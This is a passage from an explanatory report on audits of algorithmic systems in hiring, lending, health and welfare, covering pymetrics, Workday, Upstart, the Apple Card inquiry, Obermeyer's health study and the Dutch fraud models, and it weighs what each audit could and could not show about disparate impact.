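The last column is higher than the share of positions because some of the affected jobs drew many applications. If Black and Asian applicants for these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 11,500 more applications from Black candidates and 29,300 more from Asian candidates would have advanced. Disparate impact against Black applicants appeared in 16.7 per cent of computing and mathematical positions, compared with 3.1 per cent of sales positions. Disparate impact by sex was much rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one.

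These results are strong evidence that a vendor can try to remove bias from every model and still produce disparities in some jobs. They do not show that pymetrics or its clients broke the law. The researchers had no data on how well recommended candidates later performed, so they could not judge whether the disparities were justified. They also could not tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model at similar cost.

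The Stanford article claims that such tools "increase racial bias", which goes further than the paper. To show an increase, the researchers would need to know how the same employers chose candidates without pymetrics. The nearest comparison in the paper is an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 per cent of positions. But that experiment measured callbacks for equally good résumés, so the 7 per cent and the 10.6 per cent measure different things.

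About 60 per cent of applicants had no race on record, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask for it. Bommasani and colleagues did not have applicants' names, so they did not try to infer race. They expect that the missing data led them to underestimate the problem, because they missed some affected applicants and could not test positions where too few people had stated their race. They are probably right about the number of people affected. It is harder to tell whether they underestimated the share of positions affected, because the applicants who stated their race may differ from those who did not, and the positions left out could be better or worse than the ones tested.

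Many of the applicants were also outside the United States. Only 16 per cent gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule can still serve as a benchmark for these jobs, but American discrimination law may not apply to many of them.

### Applicants rejected everywhere

When many employers use one vendor, the same applicant may fail with all of them. Pymetrics kept each applicant's game results and reused them for any other application within 330 days, so one poor result could count against an applicant throughout that period. More than one employer used 42 of the company's models, and anyone who failed one of these models at one employer would automatically fail it at another.

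Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were not recommended for any of them. If every position had rejected 42 per cent of applicants independently, the figure would have been about 3 per cent (0.42⁴). Bommasani and colleagues instead used each position's own rejection rate to calculate the expected figure. They found that rejection from every position was significantly more common than independent decisions would produce, however many positions people had applied to. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4 per cent of them, about 21 people, were rejected from all ten.

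They then ran the same comparison on the applications from Kline and colleagues' experiment, which went to companies that, as far as anyone knows, did not share a vendor. In that experiment, the number of universal rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their invented candidates to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in quality. Even employers who never shared a vendor would tend to reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality and that this affects the finding. The reused game results and shared models surely account for some of the excess, but the data do not show how much.

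The team also tested whether the rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere. Pymetrics rescored a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, which produced usable results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of them. Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also simulated smaller numbers of applications, picking models at random from those that people with overlapping applications had faced. Applicants needed 25 attempts to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. In the actual records, 84 per cent of people had applied only once.

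### Barcelona's job-matching service

Galdón-Clavell audited staff decisions as well as software. The audit covers September 2017 to September 2022 and divides the work of the service, Barcelona Activa, into seven stages, from the employer's vacancy through the analyst's search on the vendor's TalentClue platform to the shortlist and the employer's final decision.

Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor who stopped there would have found no disparity between men and women. But the service did not systematically collect employers' decisions, so the hiring figure rests on the weakest part of the data. The shortlists are better documented, and they show large differences between types of job:

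| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men in low-paid and part-time jobs but worse in the others. Analysts also matched women to vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average. This gap appeared within 15 of the 20 sectors and was significant in 12, so women's tendency to work in lower-paid sectors does not fully explain it. In real estate and architecture, women were 27 per cent of the matched candidates but under 15 per cent of those shortlisted. In healthcare, where women were already the majority, their share was higher among shortlisted candidates.

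Candidates aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group, but also the widest gap between men (13.3 per cent) and women (10.4 per cent). None of the almost half a million records was for a person aged 55 or over. Galdón-Clavell lists several possible explanations, including exclusion by employers or analysts, a failure to register older people, and a cut-off that somebody applied when preparing the data. A cut-off or a registration problem seems more likely to produce a count of zero than thousands of separate choices by analysts, but any of these would be worth fixing.

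Women could be shortlisted less often than men even if nobody considers sex. Analysts shortlisted candidates with higher qualifications about 40 per cent less often than those who had only finished secondary school, perhaps because employers filling junior jobs avoid people they consider overqualified. Women were about 60 per cent of the candidates with degrees and 37 per cent of those with a secondary certificate, so avoiding graduates would exclude more women than men.

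The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18 to 9 per cent, which would shrink the gap even if nothing else changed but does not explain all of the narrowing. If there were about as many men as women, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. Galdón-Clavell found no record of anyone retraining the system or taking deliberate action, and could not tell whether the service had become fairer or the mix of candidates and jobs had changed.

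The most serious limitation is the lack of data on candidates' skills or work experience. If the men matched to full-time jobs had more relevant experience, some of the gap could be justified. Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences cannot explain the gap, because analysts chose whom to match with each vacancy, but the analysts' choices could still reflect differences in experience. Most of the main gaps are too large to plausibly be due to chance, although the significance tests somewhat overstate the certainty if they count a candidate matched to several vacancies as several people.

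The paper recommends continuous monitoring with independent support. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an auditing firm, and so has a commercial interest in this advice, but it is sensible given how much the gap changed in five years.

### What earlier auditors could examine

Wilson, Mislove and their co-authors published the pymetrics-funded audit in 2021. They inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid disparate impact. This is compatible with what Bommasani and colleagues later found, because a model can meet a fairness limit on the records used to build it and break that limit when different people apply. The 2021 audit did not examine what happened to applicants after launch, and its seven models were a small selection compared with the 555 in the later data set.

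ORCAA's review of HireVue relied on documents and interviews. These can show whether a company has considered a risk and made someone responsible for it, but they can't independently show whether the software rejects more people from one group. That is a large gap for such a widely used product. By May 2023, more than 60 per cent of the hundred largest American companies were using HireVue's algorithms, according to a report cited by Bommasani and colleagues.

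| Audit | Main evidence | What the evidence could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Pymetrics, 2021 | Code and seven models | How real applicants fared |
| HireVue | Documents and interviews | Whether the software treated groups equally |
| Bommasani and colleagues | 4.2 million applications, with scores and game results | How pymetrics built its models, and whom employers hired |
| Galdón-Clavell | Five years of records and a map of the process | How TalentClue matched people, and how qualified they were |

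Bommasani and colleagues also had more independence than the team that pymetrics had funded in 2021. Pymetrics supplied the data under a contract that gave the company 30 days to review a draft and remove confidential information, but no power to veto the findings. The researchers had to delete the data when the contract expired at the end of 2025, so nobody can now rerun the analysis without the company's help. Pymetrics deserves credit for agreeing to the study. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

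### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence that it would not give an auditor. The most closely watched case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its hiring tools. All of them rejected him, some within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims continue.

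In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) believed this was the first such decision in the country about AI in hiring. Mobley only had to meet a "low bar" at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday has also argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive explains that two federal appeals courts agree, but a 2017 decision in the district where Mobley sued reached the opposite conclusion. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday. Lawyers at Duane Morris stress that this was not a ruling on whether the tools discriminate.

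In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent all affected applicants in a class action over alleged discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the class on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people in the age group. Judge Rita Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

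The case has already made public some facts that an outside tester could not have discovered. The plaintiffs are challenging three features that two companies built and trained on different data. Each employer can switch these features on or off. Of the employers that rejected or ignored the plaintiffs, some 112 had switched on at least one, and nearly 500 had switched on none. When Fortune (2025) asked about the lawsuit, Workday said that its tools are not trained to use or identify protected characteristics. It had also recently announced two outside accreditations for responsible AI development. Neither an accreditation nor leaving race out of the data rules out proxies for race. Mobley's résumé, for instance, lists Morehouse, a historically Black college.

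Workday argues that the plaintiffs had the same experience, rejection or silence, with both sets of employers. That similarity is weak evidence either way. According to testimony that the plaintiffs cite, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. Most people would therefore report rejection or silence whether or not an AI feature had ranked them. A better test would compare each group's selection rates at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on. An expert with the right records could run this test, but an auditor could not do so without Workday's cooperation.

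The court may still never see such a comparison. Workday says the data it handed over contain no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. The result also depends on how actively the lawyers gather evidence. In a January 2026 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California complained that the plaintiffs' counsel appeared "to have done little" to gather the evidence for a motion due two days later. Much of what companies hand over in such cases stays confidential, and a settlement could end this one before anyone publishes selection rates.

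## What have audits of lending systems found?

For years, many American lenders have tested their credit models for discrimination, partly because regulators might check, but they seldom publish the results. The most detailed public record concerns Upstart, an online lender that let an independent monitor examine its model under an agreement that ran from December 2020 to March 2024.

### How US lenders test for discrimination

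The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers every kind of credit, and mortgages and other home loans are also covered by the federal Fair Housing Act. Relman Colfax, the civil-rights law firm acting as monitor, describes the usual tests in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021).

The lender first checks whether the model uses a protected trait or a "close proxy" for one. Lenders often define a close proxy narrowly, as a variable that predicts repayment only or mostly because it correlates with the trait. A postcode that correlates with race could therefore pass if it also predicted repayment among people of the same race.

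Next, the lender compares outcomes between groups. For approvals it uses the impact ratio, and for prices the standardised mean difference:

(average rate for the protected group − average rate for the comparison group) / standard deviation of all rates

Suppose Black borrowers pay 22 per cent interest on average, white borrowers pay 20 per cent, and the standard deviation is 8 points. The price measure is the gap divided by the standard deviation, or 2/8 = 0.25. Many lenders investigate further only if the impact ratio is below 0.90 or the price measure is above 0.30, so they would not investigate this price gap, although it could cost a Black borrower up to $200 a year on a $10,000 loan. The 0.90 threshold for approvals is stricter than the four-fifths rule because a developer can change an automated model and calculate the effect in advance, which is harder with most hiring tests.

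Lenders who follow this method do not adjust for income or credit history when measuring the gap, because adjusting would assume that there is no fairer way to use these criteria, even though the criteria themselves may be legitimate. If the gap is large enough, lenders have to identify the business need the model serves, usually predicting repayment, and search for a less discriminatory alternative.

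### Why Upstart agreed to a monitor

Upstart's lending model uses applicants' education as well as their credit records. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that graduates of colleges with many Black or Hispanic students were charged more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. After letters from senators and talks with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, it agreed to let Relman Colfax test the model and publish reports. Upstart and the two groups said they wanted to show how such tests work on a real lending model.

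Before the tests began, Upstart changed its model to group colleges by graduates' income instead of students' admission test scores. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belonged to one minority group, so that these colleges had the same average as the rest. The monitor did not test what difference this made.

### What the monitor found

The monitor had applicants' ages and guessed their sex from their first names. It estimated their race with the weighted form of BISG, which can understate gaps between racial groups. The estimates for Native American and multiracial applicants were too unreliable to use.

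In early 2021 and again a year later, only Black applicants had an impact ratio below 0.90. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced some disparities in interest rates, but none above 0.30. The monitor found no evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, national origin or sex, but it could not test whether the model combined harmless variables into a proxy. Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

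The monitor then searched for alternative models by removing variables and changing the model's settings. Relman Colfax (2022) focuses on two of them, Model 2 and Model 4. The errors in the table are in points on a confidential scale Upstart uses to measure how well it predicts default and early repayment.

| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
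| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.90 or above |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart would have earned more in fees from either model, while its partners would have borne the expected loss. Model 2 predicted default as well as the existing model did. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had already updated its model before the analysis was finished.

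### The dispute over accuracy

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy a company should give up for a smaller disparity. Both tested models by repeatedly training them on most of the data and measuring their errors on the part left out. These invented results show how they could reach opposite conclusions:

| Part left out | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
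| Existing model's error | 980 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,020 | 1,000 |
| Alternative's error | 984 | 995 | 1,005 | 1,015 | 1,026 | 1,005 |

Upstart compares the models part by part. The alternative is worse every time, by 4 to 6 points, so Upstart would reject the alternative because chance is not a credible explanation for the gap. The monitor looks at how much the existing model's results vary. Their average has a standard error of about 7 points, so the alternative is within the range of performance the company had already accepted. In the real data, the standard error was 10 points, and Model 2 fell within the accepted range but Model 4 did not.

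Upstart's method is the better test of whether one model is less accurate than another, because it compares the two directly. Some parts of the data are harder to predict, but this affects both models alike and cancels out. The monitor's range depends on the number of parts, and would have shrunk to about 5 points if the monitor had used 15 parts instead of five.

But a real difference can be too small to matter. In one experiment, an alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the years used to build it and only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The monitor interpreted this result cautiously because it had used a simplified model and some information from the later loans had influenced the alternative's design. It argued more persuasively that developers build the existing model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure, so an alternative will usually do slightly worse. A company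 that demands equal accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative, and its testing may become "window-dressing".

A limit based on money would probably have been more useful than either test. The estimated 3.6 per cent loss of profit is a substantial objection to Model 2. However, the estimate assumes that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, and the monitor had evidence that that model exaggerated the risk of default.

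Relman Colfax (2024) reports that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and tests before every update. Upstart also developed a search based on adversarial debiasing but, citing the cost, planned to use it for disparate impact only when the ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not verify how well this worked, so the public reports do not show whether the gap for Black applicants narrowed.

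### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar gaps. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes the regulator's examination of Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions.

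The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, using regression to control for differences in their finances. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no policy of treating women differently, and the bank could explain each decision that drew a complaint with factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage. The department concluded that the bank had not unlawfully discriminated, but criticised it for poor explanations and for making customers wait six months before they could appeal.

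This is good evidence against a double standard for men and women with the same credit record. It is weaker evidence about disparate impact, because the regression adjusted for factors that might cause it. If women have thinner credit histories because mortgages are in their husbands' names, comparing them only with men who have equally thin histories will hide the effect. The department did not publish approval rates by sex or report a search for a less discriminatory model, but it acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination.

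### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

Earnest used the average default rate among borrowers from an applicant's college as one variable in its lending decisions. The state said this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. A separate rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, drop the variable and the rule, and report regularly to the state.

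The settlement is not a court finding, and the announcement includes no approval rates. But a college's default rate describes other people who went there, so a lender that wants to use it should at least test whether it improves predictions enough to justify the disparity. Earnest could easily have run that test.

### Are algorithms fairer than loan officers?

Audits of one company cannot show whether its customers would have done better with a human. Economists have studied this in mortgages, where lenders record applicants' race. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo of the Federal Reserve (2022) compared lenders' decisions with the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, which do not receive the applicant's race. Minority applicants were less likely to get the software's approval, and differences in recorded risk, such as credit scores and debt, explained most of the gap in refusals. The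 remaining gap was one to two percentage points, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of it. Discrimination by loan officers could therefore explain only a small part of the gap in refusals, but like the Apple Card regression, the study does not test whether the underwriting criteria are justified.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) studied interest rates on mortgages for which the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bear the risk of default. These companies charge lenders for that risk according to the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value, so borrowers who match on both should pay about the same. Black and Latino borrowers paid more, at a total cost of over $450 million a year across these and government-insured loans. The evidence that algorithms price loans more fairly is mixed. In a 2019 draft of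 the study, the gap was 40 per cent smaller at online lenders, but in the published version it was similar for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mortgages and smaller only for some government-insured loans. Bhutta and Hizmo (2021) found, in a sample of government-insured loans, that differences in upfront payments offset the gaps in interest rates.

Upstart's chief executive argued in testimony to Congress that a more accurate model approves more people at lower interest rates, especially Black and Hispanic applicants (Girouard, 2021). But in the southern European data that Alcarva analysed, the more accurate models had wider disparities. Even the simplest model, which received no sensitive data, had a true positive rate 16.5 percentage points lower for the disadvantaged group.

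Both claims could be true. If a new model raises the approval rate from 40 to 60 per cent in one group and from 30 to 40 per cent in another, both groups are approved more often, but the impact ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.67. An auditor should report the approval rates as well as the ratio.

### The change to US credit rules

In 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required Upstart to test its model for adverse impact as a condition of a letter about how the bureau would treat the company. On 22 April 2026 the bureau removed disparate impact from its equal-credit rules. According to Husch Blackwell, the bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the about 64,500 comments it received opposed it.

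The bureau's main reason is the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the bureau does not think this phrase refers to the effects of an action. The rule also carries out the president's order to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority.

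Critics reply that the act itself allows disparate-impact claims, so the bureau has no authority to abolish them. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) says the rule reverses 50 years of protection, and sued in May with three other organisations. Two of the three are companies that sell statistical analysis or software, so they also have a commercial interest. One of them, BLDS, worked on the Upstart tests. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit in October.

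The rule took effect on 21 July, and the plaintiffs in the first case did not ask the judge to suspend it. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments in that case will continue until 12 January 2027. It predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court and that the Court may side with the bureau, because the act lacks the language that usually supports disparate-impact claims.

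The change could matter a great deal. Upstart's variables passed the proxy tests, and only the disparate-impact test led to a search for a better model. A lender that now checks only for protected traits and close proxies could miss a similar gap.

Lenders still have legal reasons to test for more than that. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to home loans, covers disparate impact. Some states also enforce their own rules. Mortgage lenders are challenging New Jersey's rule in court, arguing that it pushes them towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). In states without such rules, lenders face much less pressure to test personal loans, car loans and credit cards, particularly since the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact in August (Berry,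 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). It is not yet clear how many lenders have cut back on testing.

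## What have audits of welfare, health and police systems found?

Bias can come from the outcome that developers choose to predict, as the best-known audit of a health algorithm showed.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more doctors' appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to decide who needs one most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, the data used to calculate them, and records of the patients' later health and costs. They contacted the manufacturer only after they had finished.

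The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients' costs averaged $5,147 and white patients' averaged $4,995. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

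The reason is that the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible causes, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Whatever the cause, a model that uses cost to measure illness will underestimate how ill Black patients are, even if it predicts cost accurately.

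To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute the higher figure to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. However, the increase was smaller when Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on different targets. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each new model scored highest.

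| Model predicts | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The simulation gave a higher figure partly because it used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real model has to predict. Changing the target still almost doubled the Black share without any fairness algorithm.

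Doctors corrected very little of the bias. They reviewed patients who scored above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if patients with the same scores had been picked at random.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and costs. Under the old target, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new target reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

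Predicting costs was an understandable choice. The programme was partly meant to save money, and a Society of Actuaries review judged the accuracy of ten widely used products by how well they predicted costs. An auditor who compared the scores only with costs would have passed the software. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that auditors should ask who chose a system's objective and what the alternatives were. The health case supports their argument, but even a better target may be imperfect, because Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than white patients and doctors may have missed more of their illnesses.

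Even a perfect measure of need does not determine how large the gap between groups will be. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows that serving the neediest first can widen relative gaps as resources shrink. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for help, and the neediest category contains 40 people from group A and 10 from group B. With 150 places, the programme can help all 50 of them and two-thirds of the other applicants, which is 80 per cent of A and 70 per cent of B. With only 50 places, it helps 40 per cent of A and 10 per cent of B. The impact ratio falls from 0.88 to 0.25, although the ranking is the same. This gap may be justified, since A has more people in severe need, but an auditor should repeat the test after a budget cut.

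### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to build risk profiles for fraud in childcare benefits. The algorithm treated dual nationality and low income as signs of risk, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that officials penalised families on mere suspicion. One mother, Chermaine Leysner, got a letter in 2012 telling her to repay her childcare allowance going back to 2008. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and that the government resigned in 2021.

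In 2020 the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed that the Dutch tax authority had kept secret blacklists of suspected fraudsters for two decades. An audit later found that officials had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance".

The algorithm's share of the harm is less certain. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, notes that the model was only one of the ways officials chose parents to investigate, and that the extent of its role remains unclear. A fairer model would have changed which families came under suspicion, but officials could still have demanded years of repayments without proof.

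Dutch fraud detection had another setback in 2020, when a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a government system for identifying possible welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life (Galdón-Clavell).

### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) examined nine algorithms then in use, chosen partly for their risk and their impact on citizens. The court checked them against a list of basic requirements that it had written in 2021 because the government had none.

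Three of the nine algorithms met all the requirements. One judged whether people were medically fit to drive, one matched traffic fines to number plates and one checked benefit payments. A police system that forecasts where and when incidents are likely failed several requirements, and the police did not check it for bias. The office that handles identity data could not verify that its software judged passport photographs correctly, and the court warned that this could lead to discrimination. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

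These findings are mostly about safeguards, so they don't establish whether the police forecasts were biased, only that the police could not have known either way. This kind of audit has the advantage of breadth, because few outside researchers could get nine agencies to answer the same questions.

The state secretary for digitisation promised immediate action, but the Netherlands Court of Audit found the reaction of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). It also warned that switching an algorithm off has drawbacks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and got fewer warnings of possible misuse.

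Progress was slow. According to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), the court counted 433 AI systems in October 2024 that the government was using or had tested. About half had not had a proper risk assessment, and only 5 per cent were in the public register of algorithms. The Dutch privacy regulator had warned that July that agencies were still widely using discriminatory algorithms (Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024)).

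### Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The city investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some only had to send in documents, while investigators went into other recipients' homes and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there.

Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine WIRED, published a reconstruction of the model in 2023. Getting the code and the finished model took almost two years of records requests and negotiation. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, but accidentally left them in the source code of a web page of charts. The journalists used the data, which contained no names or addresses, and planned to delete them after publication.

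The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The journalists used a version of the paired test to isolate the effect of each input. For sex, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, and compared the scores. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to land in the highest-risk tenth. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to land there as those with good Dutch. When the journalists changed several inputs at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to land there as a single Dutch man.

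Parents were over-represented in the highest-risk tenth by a factor of 1.7. Changing only that trait, by recording everyone as the parent of one child, gave a factor of only 1.09. Most of the over-representation therefore came from other characteristics that parents tended to share, such as having been in a relationship.

Age had the greatest influence on the score, and younger people scored higher. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size as the training data would have had about 880, so young people's scores were based on very little evidence.

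The reconstruction is strong evidence that sex and language skills changed people's scores. It could not show how often the model was wrong about each group, because the journalists did not know which people in the data had broken the rules. Some of the combinations of traits they invented may also be rare in real life, such as a 60-year-old with a toddler.

Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, although some accounts, including the Pulitzer Center's, credit the investigation with stopping it. The city said its own assessments had found bias that it could not remove. It also admitted that it had never run a script in its code that tested whether the model flagged some groups too often.

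### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which new welfare applications investigators should examine. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of faulty applications and treat groups more fairly than its caseworkers did. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. The city chose an explainable type of model, consulted experts and published an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The consultancy Deloitte approved the project. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop some inputs but still opposed the pilot. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate.

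Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw published their investigation of the project in June 2025. The city gave them the code and several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports suggests this arrangement as a template for other audits, but it requires auditors to trust the results they are given, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

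Amsterdam decided to compare the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, counting everyone in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. These are the first model's results, in per cent:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7 | 17.7 |
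| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not merit investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9 | 43.9 |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6 | 33.3 |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last, because more of the Dutch applicants it flagged had done nothing wrong. The figures imply that 47 per cent of Dutch and 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants in the data merited investigation. When base rates differ between groups, the measures will usually disagree. These base rates are also uncertain, because city staff decided which applications merited investigation and the city admitted that this involved subjective judgement.

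The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. This nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between parents and other applicants widened, and the city had not tested for that. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still be unfair to narrower groups, such as migrant women.

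In the summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighed model. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and the people it flagged were about as likely to merit investigation as those the caseworkers had flagged. It now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

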